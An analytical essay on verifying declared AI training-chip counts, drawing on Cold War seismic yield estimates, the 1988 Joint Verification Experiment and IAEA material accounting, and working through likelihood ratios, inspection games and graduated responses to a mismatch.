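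Critics of the Soviet Union distrusted the correction for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to avoid a confrontation. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then counted as compliant, but within a year newer tests again appeared to be about twice the 150-kiloton limit. The geology justified a correction of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, more than the 0.24 needed to lower a reading from 300 to 150 kilotons, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of a correction that made apparent violations disappear.

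Accusers also pointed to a jump in the size of the largest tests at the Kazakh site about two years after the limit took effect. They argued that if the earlier tests had been at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones must have exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment offers other explanations. The largest tests there had also been small for two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. The accusers' argument needed an assumption about Soviet intentions because seismic data alone could not determine absolute yields.

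Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to account for geological differences between the two test sites. Sykes and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site from 1976 to 1986, using a correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where they were available reduced the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150.

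Even full compliance should produce a few readings above the 150-kiloton limit, since half of all tests at exactly the limit should read above it. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. An analyst who picked out the highest reading could therefore accuse a compliant country.

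This reply still depended on the size of the correction. With a correction of 0.25 instead of 0.35, a test estimated at 150 kilotons would have been estimated at 201. The seismologists had good independent evidence for 0.35, but Sykes and colleagues had chosen it partly to make the yield estimates from P waves agree with those from surface waves. The most direct way to settle the size of the correction was to measure a Soviet explosion on site.

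### The experiment of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed in advance that each explosion would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans used CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the rock around the bomb. Engineers lower a cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that holds the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable and shortens the electrical circuit, and a larger explosion shortens it faster. This method doesn't depend on how well the deep Earth transmits seismic waves.

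The Soviet explosion took place on September 14, 1988. According to a newspaper report that Sykes cites, the American team measured 115 kilotons on site and the Soviet team measured 122. The governments kept the official figures classified. The reported values fit the line that Sykes and colleagues had drawn earlier, with the correction of about 0.35. Without the correction, the estimate for the same explosion would have been roughly 330 kilotons, more than twice the limit.

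Sykes found further support in yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989 for some older tests. He fitted a line without using those yields, and it closely predicted the values for three large explosions at Shagan River (125, 140 and 165 kilotons, all before the limit took effect). This was a useful check because the published figures were unverified and came from the accused country. To pass it, invented figures would have had to match the seismic records of stations around the world.

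One measured explosion did not calibrate the whole test site. Sykes compared P waves with Lg waves and found that P waves from the northeastern part of Shagan River were 0.145 magnitude units weaker than those from the southwest. An analyst who used the southwestern calibration everywhere would estimate northeastern yields about a third too low, which would favor the Soviet Union. Calibration therefore has to cover each area where conditions differ, and it can strengthen an accusation as well as weaken it.

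Sykes's revised estimates illustrate the difference between precision and accuracy. For 66 explosions above 10 kilotons, his P-wave and Lg estimates agreed to within a factor of 1.14 on average. But he allowed for an error of up to a factor of 1.2 in the calibration line, which averaging could not reduce. Five tests between the date the limit took effect and mid-1988 had estimates above 150 kilotons, ranging from 157 to 170. He judged all five consistent with compliance but conceded that he could not confidently rule out violations of 10% or less.

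The two countries had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty a year would not count as violations, because bomb designers can't predict yields exactly. Such a breach, covered by what van der Vink and Paine call the "whoops" clause, would still be cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations. The American government raised its concerns privately with the Soviet Union before the 1984 report, but it published the charge before anyone had calibrated the test site. The United States finally ratified the treaty in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits to the success of the joint experiment.

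### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA faces a different measurement problem. Under safeguards agreements, states declare the nuclear material in their civilian plants, and the agency checks that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. Some plants handle plutonium as powder or in solution, so inspectors can't simply count items. Instead, the operator closes a material balance, usually about once a year:

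material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and no material had been lost, the answer would be zero. In practice it is a few grams or kilograms above or below zero, because each term has a measurement error and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. If the measurement errors are independent, their variances add as they do in a chip count, but the errors are in kilograms rather than logarithms.

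The IAEA judges the result against a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which somebody could make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's planning generally uses a false-alarm probability of 5% or less and a detection probability of 90 or 95% for the loss it wants to detect.

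Suppose a small plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 310 and ends with 85. The material unaccounted for is 5 kilograms. If the plant measures each of the four figures with a standard error of 0.5%, the errors are 0.5, 1.5, 1.55 and 0.43 kilograms, and the standard deviation of the balance is

√(0.5² + 1.5² + 1.55² + 0.43²) = 2.25 kilograms

With a 5% false-alarm probability, the alarm threshold is 1.645 times the standard deviation, or 3.7 kilograms. The plant's balance of 5 kilograms exceeds it. If nothing had been diverted or lost, measurement error alone would produce a balance at least that high about 1.3% of the time. The system works well at this size, because a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm 97% of the time.

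A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a material balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the material, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities.

| | Small plant | Large reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the balance | 2.25 kg | 80 kg |
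| Alarm threshold (5% false alarms) | 3.7 kg | 132 kg |
| Chance of catching a loss of 8 kg | 97% | 6% |
| Loss caught 90% of the time | 6.6 kg | 234 kg |

At the large plant, an alarm is barely more likely when one significant quantity is missing than when nothing is, because the measurement error grows with the amount of material while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. To catch a loss of 8 kilograms 90% of the time, the plant would have to measure its material balance to within about 0.03%, about thirty times better than the planning figure.

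Closing the balance more often only partly helps. If the plant closed it monthly, each balance would cover about 670 kilograms and have a standard deviation of 6.7 kilograms, so the agency could catch a sudden loss of about 20 kilograms. A slow diversion of less than a kilogram a month would still be too small to detect in any single balance. Adding up the twelve balances gives a standard deviation of 23 kilograms if their errors are independent, but 80 kilograms if they all come from the same badly calibrated tank, an error that only recalibrating the tank would remove.

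The IAEA therefore supplements accounting at large plants with cameras, seals and instruments that track material through the process, because anyone diverting plutonium has to move it as well as falsify the records. These methods provide evidence with different sources of error, though they don't make the annual balance more accurate.

Inspectors investigate an alarm by checking the records for mistakes and repeating measurements, and they may ask the operator to clean out equipment. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had accumulated inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where instruments could measure it only roughly. The agency did not accuse Japan of diverting it. The operator recovered much of the material and improved its measurements, and by late 1996 the unexplained amount had fallen below 10 kilograms.

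Only the IAEA's Board of Governors can formally find that a state has broken its obligations. The Board can also report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place. A state that blocks an investigation can therefore face consequences even if nobody has shown that it diverted anything.

### Why chip counts are harder

Seismologists had far more cases to study than a chip verifier is likely to have. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) had 94 presumed explosions at Shagan River alone, so analysts could compare the whole pattern of tests with the limit. Sykes found that many yields clustered near 138 kilotons, just below the limit, as they would if the Soviet Union were designing its bombs to comply. A developer may release only a few models large enough to matter. Its declared chip stock can also change between releases, so even estimates from many models might not measure the same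 number.

Seismologists also agreed that yield rises with magnitude and on why hot rock absorbs waves, though they argued about the size of the site correction. The rock doesn't change between tests, so a calibration made in 1988 could be used to reassess explosions from the 1970s. But training methods improve so quickly that a benchmark curve calibrated on one generation of models may be wrong for the next. Training runs with known chip counts can still expose a biased method, but the correction may soon be out of date.

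Evasion is also easier in AI training than in nuclear testing. A country can muffle a small nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered no evasion method credible above 10 kilotons, far below the treaty limit. A developer can change what a verifier infers by training on another model's outputs or starting from someone else's weights, and it might do either for ordinary commercial reasons.

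The test ban also limited yield, the same quantity that seismologists were estimating, so a reliable estimate above 150 kilotons showed a breach, even if the two countries might excuse it as accidental. A reliable estimate of more chips than a developer declared could still have an innocent explanation, because the developer may have rented the extra chips. The IAEA also has an advantage over a verifier with only a released model, because it can inspect the plant and repeat the operator's measurements, while the verifier can't examine the chips.

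The errors in a chip count are also much larger than those in a seismic estimate. At a 5% false-accusation rate, a calibrated seismic network could detect a test at about 1.5 times the limit 90% of the time, and an uncalibrated one could do the same at 2.8 times the limit. If the training compute F is known only to within a factor of 3, a chip count can reliably detect only an understatement of ninefold or more. Calibration could not remove most of that difference unless it also gave the verifier a much better estimate of F.

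## Deciding what to do with a mismatch

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 declarations, of which 50 are false, and flags 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It then flags 30 false declarations and about 48 true ones, so about 61% of the flagged declarations are true. The probability that an accusation is right depends partly on the base rate, the share of all declarations that are false, so a 5% false-accusation rate doesn't mean that 95% of accusations are right.

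| Share of declarers who cheat | Share of flagged declarers who told the truth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 8% |

Nobody has measured the base rate for chip declarations, and analysts could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten. They can at least separate that disagreement from the evidence by working in odds:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

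The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the declarer cheated, divided by its probability if the declarer told the truth. A 5% base rate of violations means odds of 1 to 19. Crossing the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 60% / 5%, or 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 19, a 39% chance of a violation.

This calculation treats all flags alike, although a mismatch ratio R of 4 only just crosses the threshold of 3.5 and is much weaker evidence than an R of 20. For a particular R, the verifier should compare how probable that value is under each explanation. If the alternative to a truthful declarer at the limit is one that understated its stock by exactly the observed ratio, which is the lie that fits best, the likelihood ratio is

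exp((ln R)² / 2σ²)

In the running example, where the verifier knows F within 3×, the likelihood ratio is only about 5, which raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 21%. The developer therefore probably told the truth, even though the mismatch excludes the declaration at 95% confidence. If the verifier knows F only within 10×, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 and the chance of a violation is about 8%.

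Those figures assume that a truthful developer would have needed every declared chip. If it would have used only half of them, the likelihood ratio for an R of 4 rises to about 38, and the chance of a violation rises to about two in three. Evidence about how the developer normally divides its chips between training and other work could therefore matter as much as a better estimate of F.

### Screening many models

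If a verifier tests 20 truthful developers at the limit, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reduce that to 5%, the verifier would have to raise the threshold for each model from 3.5 to about 8.6. Its chance of catching a fivefold understatement would then fall from 68% to 24%.

A verifier that analyzes only suspicious models has the same problem, though it is harder to notice. Suppose the verifier first makes a quick estimate for every model and continues only when R is above 2. About 18% of truthful declarers at the limit would exceed that threshold by chance. If the full analysis uses the same estimate of F, 27% of those selected will also exceed 3.5. The verifier may still report a 5% false-accusation rate, but that rate applies to all the models it screened, not to those it selected.

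If the verifier chose a model because of separate evidence, such as a shipping record or an informant's tip, the chip count is still a fresh test with its usual error rate, and the developer has a higher prior chance of having cheated. The verifier should therefore record why it chose each model before it calculates R.

Errors that many models share, such as an outdated benchmark curve, cause false flags to occur together. The table shows 20 truthful developers at the limit, each tested at the 5% level.

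| Share of the error variance common to all models | Chance of at least one false flag | Average number of false flags when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 1.6 |
| half | 34% | 2.9 |
| all | 5% | 20 |

The verifier makes one false flag on average in every row, but with shared errors it will usually flag nobody and occasionally flag a whole group. A verifier that sees several flags at once should check whether one mistake in its method could have produced them all before it treats them as confirming each other.

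### The cost of each mistake

How sure the verifier should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a violation, C_false the cost of accusing a truthful declarer, and C_missed the cost of not accusing a false one. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not accusing has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

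If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed violation, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If the prior odds of a violation are 1 to 19, the verifier needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 190. If F is known to within a factor of 3, a chip count alone provides that only once R reaches about 12. In the example, that is a central estimate of 96,000 chips against 8,000 declared. If F is known only to within a factor of 10, R would have to be about 110.

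The case for a lower threshold is that a missed violation may be impossible to reverse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI, in which nothing can restore the earlier position if one country secretly resumes and the other finds out too late. In its illustrative calibration, a country six months behind the paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that resumes two years in needs only 5.7 months. A chip count can easily arrive later than that. If training lasts 95 days and the developer releases the model three months afterwards, the verifier can't begin its estimate until about six months after the run started.

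False accusations can also end an agreement. In Gan's game, a finding of a violation leads the other country to restart development, and Gan assumes that every finding is true. We can still use the game's payoffs to roughly estimate the loss from a false finding. A country gets 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. It loses 1.5 by restarting after a false finding and 0.4 by failing to respond to a real breakout. To maximize its expected payoff, it should restart only if the probability of a breakout is above 1.5/(1.5 + 0.4), or about 79%.

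Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the 79% is only an example. But the threshold is high even in a model where a breakout discovered late can't be undone. Once the rival has broken out, responding recovers little, and most of the benefit of detection comes from discouraging the breakout. The cost rule omits that benefit because it treats the base rate as fixed.

### When the declarer reacts

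An inspection game is a model in which the inspected party chooses whether to cheat, knowing how the inspector will check. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) say the aim is to find an inspection scheme that ideally makes compliance the inspected party's best choice.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version with false alarms. A state gains d if it cheats undetected, loses b if the inspector catches it, and loses f if the inspector falsely accuses it. If α is the false-accusation rate and D the detection probability, the state does better by complying when

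D > (d + fα) / (b + d)

The right-hand side rises with α, because a state that expects false accusations anyway has less to lose by cheating. A low threshold therefore strengthens deterrence by catching more cheats but weakens it by making honesty less rewarding.

Avenhaus first considers an inspector that decides each time whether to check at all. Let e be the cost of a false alarm to the inspector, and c − a the extra loss from missing a violation compared with catching it. If checking would deter the state, the game settles with the state cheating with a probability q given by

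1/q = 1 + ((c − a) / e) × (D / α)

With a 60% detection rate and a 5% false accusation rate, q is about 8% if a false alarm and a miss cost the inspector equally. If a false alarm costs ten times as much, q is 45%, because checking is then worthwhile only when cheating is common. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of a violation after an alarm are exactly e / (c − a), the cost ratio in the accusation rule. The state cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking, so a base rate of 5% measured under one policy might not hold under another.

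The inspector does better if it always checks and credibly announces its false-alarm rate in advance. Avenhaus shows that the inspector's best rate makes the state indifferent between cheating and complying, and that the state then complies. The next table applies this result to the chip count, where F is known within 3× and the developer is considering a fourfold understatement. It assumes a false accusation hurts the developer half as much as a true one.

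| Penalty if caught, relative to the gain from cheating | Detection probability needed | Highest threshold that deters | False-accusation rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice the gain | 34% | 5.5 | 1.3% |
| equal to the gain | 51% | 3.9 | 3.7% |
| half the gain | 68% | 2.8 | 9% |

Heavier penalties let the verifier use a higher threshold, so they can protect honest developers as well as deter dishonest ones. In Gan's game, a similar chance of detection, about 32%, is enough to deter a breakout. But deterrence at that level is fragile, because a country that misjudged the odds or valued the gain more than in the model might still cheat, and it would succeed about 68% of the time.

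The table also assumes that the developer either understates its chip count fourfold or doesn't cheat at all. A developer could instead choose a smaller understatement, or train on its hidden chips and never release the model. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat takes the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification regime detects violations only about as well as its weakest part. A well-chosen threshold for chip counts does little good if inspectors cannot find unreleased models.

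*Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so an honest developer has its own reason to help the verifier find better evidence.

### Adding other evidence

In the example, the chip count has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a finding needs 190, so other evidence has to supply a factor of about 38. The verifier can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent, meaning that once the verifier knows whether the developer cheated, one piece gives no further information about the other.

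Power use comes close to meeting that condition, because an error in F doesn't change an electricity meter's reading. If a chip and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, 8,000 chips need about 11 megawatts and 32,000 need about 45. Suppose a verifier finds an unlisted site drawing 30 megawatts. The verifier would expect to find such a site for 40% of developers with that many hidden chips, but for only 4% of truthful developers, who might be running other hardware there. The likelihood ratio from the site is then 10, and combining it with the evidence from the chip count gives a ratio of 50.

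Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart argue that rogue data centers would be hard to detect and recommend tracking the chips instead. If a search finds a hidden site 40% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist, an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 for a hidden site, which barely helps the developer.

Import records can show that chips went somewhere other than the declared destination. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Records for a single company can be more specific. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted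 about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Nvidia says Megaspeed's data centers are legitimate, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*.

National totals of smuggled chips are weak evidence about any one developer. If smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, a developer there could more easily have obtained 24,000 hidden chips, but so could all its competitors. The verifier should include such an estimate in the base rate and not count it again as evidence against a particular company.

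These estimates are also not fully independent. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving legitimate supply chains (a median of 530,000) and another from sales inside China (700,000), but some of the same chips probably appear in both. It then averaged random draws from the two, which narrowed the interval, although averaging can't remove errors that both estimates share. Two other published estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, fall within Epoch AI's range, but they support it less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's sales estimate uses the Center's method and several of its inputs.

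The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for two chip counts. Suppose estimates from a model's loss and from its benchmark scores both give an R of 4, with the same σ of 0.77 and a correlation ρ between their errors. The combined likelihood ratio is

exp((ln R)² / (σ² × (1 + ρ)))

The combined likelihood ratio is about 25 if the two estimates' errors are independent, 8.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 5 if the errors are identical, because the second estimate then adds nothing. Algorithmic progress inflates both estimates, which correlates their errors, so a verifier that multiplied 5 by 5 would overstate its case against the developers with the best training methods.

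Measurements made with the developer's cooperation can change the result most. If dated logs show that the run lasted 60 days, R rises to 6.3, the uncertainty shrinks, and the likelihood ratio increases from 5 to 27. If they show 150 days, R falls to 2.5 and the likelihood ratio to 2.3. A developer can forge logs, but it would have to make them match power bills and cloud invoices. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that regulators compare a developer's figures with energy use and the cloud provider's records. It also says that these checks can't completely rule out fraud, and that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

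### The Commission's 30% margin

Developers can estimate their own training compute far more accurately than an outsider can. Under the EU's AI Act, training compute above 1e25 FLOP triggers extra obligations. The European Commission (2025) lets developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The Commission doesn't give a confidence level for the 30%. If it is a 90% interval, an estimate of 1e26 FLOP has a range of 7e25 to 1.3e26 and a σ of about 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the best class of outside estimate. With that accuracy, the total σ of the chip count would fall from 0.77 to 0.42. The example's R of 4 would then have a likelihood ratio of about 200, just enough for a finding at the 10-to-1 cost ratio.

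A verifier can't simply adopt the 30% margin, because it is the judgment of the party under suspicion and may be optimistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and treats only a discrepancy of more than tenfold as implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance.

Epoch AI's database and the Commission's definition of training compute both include the compute behind any existing weights that the developer built on. The Commission's definition also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the developer may have generated before the run began. A verifier has to subtract any compute that the developer's own chips didn't perform during the run.

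### An accusation without published evidence

On February 23, 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from being exported to China. The official said the chips were in a data center in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

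An outsider can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a claim like this, because it depends on how often officials make such claims when they are false, and nobody outside the government can check the underlying intelligence. The official may also have had an interest in the answer, since Washington was debating how tightly to restrict chip sales. Other people soon treated the claim as settled. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quotes a former White House official saying that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" export controls. An analyst who treated that remark as separate evidence would have counted the same claim twice.

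The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical signs of American chips from the model. That made the claim harder to test, because a model without those signs would also have fitted it. But DeepSeek left at least one sign in place. The November 2026 weight analysis found a Blackwell pattern in both V4 models, which DeepSeek released in April, so the official was probably right about the type of chip. The weights don't show where the chips were, so the claim about Inner Mongolia still has no published technical support, and an export violation would depend largely on that claim.

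An earlier report, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), is more cautious about whether DeepSeek evaded export controls and reports no technical evidence that it did. The analysts couldn't confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on them. They judged it difficult to infer the hardware with certainty from a model's results. Rebuilding DeepSeek's software on the same chips would be slow and expensive, and simulation wouldn't be conclusive. They recommended looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

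The weight analysis has since weakened that judgment for the type of chip, at least where developers publish their weights and don't disguise them, but it still holds for the number of chips. A government that wants others to believe an accusation about the number of chips would have to publish its estimate of F, its assumptions about the run, and enough of its other evidence for outsiders to judge whether the pieces are independent.

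### From a question to a finding

A verifier who finds a mismatch can ask the developer about it before making an accusation. A question does little harm to a truthful developer, so the cost rule allows it at a much lower probability than a formal finding. The European Commission's powers over AI developers follow a similar order. It can request information, evaluate the model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

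The next table gives a threshold for each of four responses at a base rate of 5%. The cost ratios are illustrative, and the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate their own. The last column applies to both classes of FLOP estimate.

| Response | Cost of a mistaken response, relative to a missed violation | Probability of a violation needed | R needed, F within 3× | R needed, F within 10× | Truthful declarers at the limit who exceed it |
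|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | one-tenth | 9% | 2.4 | 5.2 | 13% |
| Data request | one-quarter | 20% | 3.9 | 13 | 4% |
| Inspection | equal | 50% | 6.4 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Finding | ten times | 91% | 12 | 110 | 0.06% |

If F is known to within 3×, the example's R of about 4 is enough to justify asking a question and barely enough to justify requesting data. If F is known only to within 10×, the same R doesn't justify even a question, although an agreement could make some questions routine for every large model.

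The verifier should first ask whether the developer rented chips or started from someone else's weights. Suppose that one in ten truthful developers had rented enough chips to produce the observed mismatch. The likelihood ratio could then never exceed 10, because rented chips would explain even a huge R as well as hidden ones would. For a ratio of 190, such innocent explanations must apply to fewer than about one truthful developer in 190. No chip count can support a finding until the verifier has ruled them out. It can do this by checking rental contracts and comparing the weights with those of other models.

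If the developer says it used only its own chips and weights, the verifier can request dated logs. Logs showing a 150-day run would lower the probability of a violation from 21% to 11%, and the verifier could reasonably stop there. Logs showing a 60-day run would raise it to 59%, enough to justify an inspection. Inspectors could then count the declared chips, check the power supply and look for undeclared sites. If they found import records ten times as likely for a developer with hidden chips as for a truthful one, the likelihood ratio would reach 270 and the probability 93%, which is above the threshold for a finding.

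Each step needs a deadline, because a developer hiding chips benefits from delay. In Gan's example, a process that takes eight months would be fast enough at the start of a pause but too slow two years later. The parties could shorten the deadlines as the pause goes on, or agree in advance on temporary measures, such as keeping the disputed cluster idle during an inspection.

A developer may also refuse to hand over its logs. Honest developers have trade secrets to protect, so a refusal is strong evidence of hidden chips only if the verifier has offered a confidential way to comply and honest developers nearly always accept it. Otherwise, the verifier can report that it could not confirm the declaration, as the IAEA can for nuclear material, without claiming that the developer hid chips.
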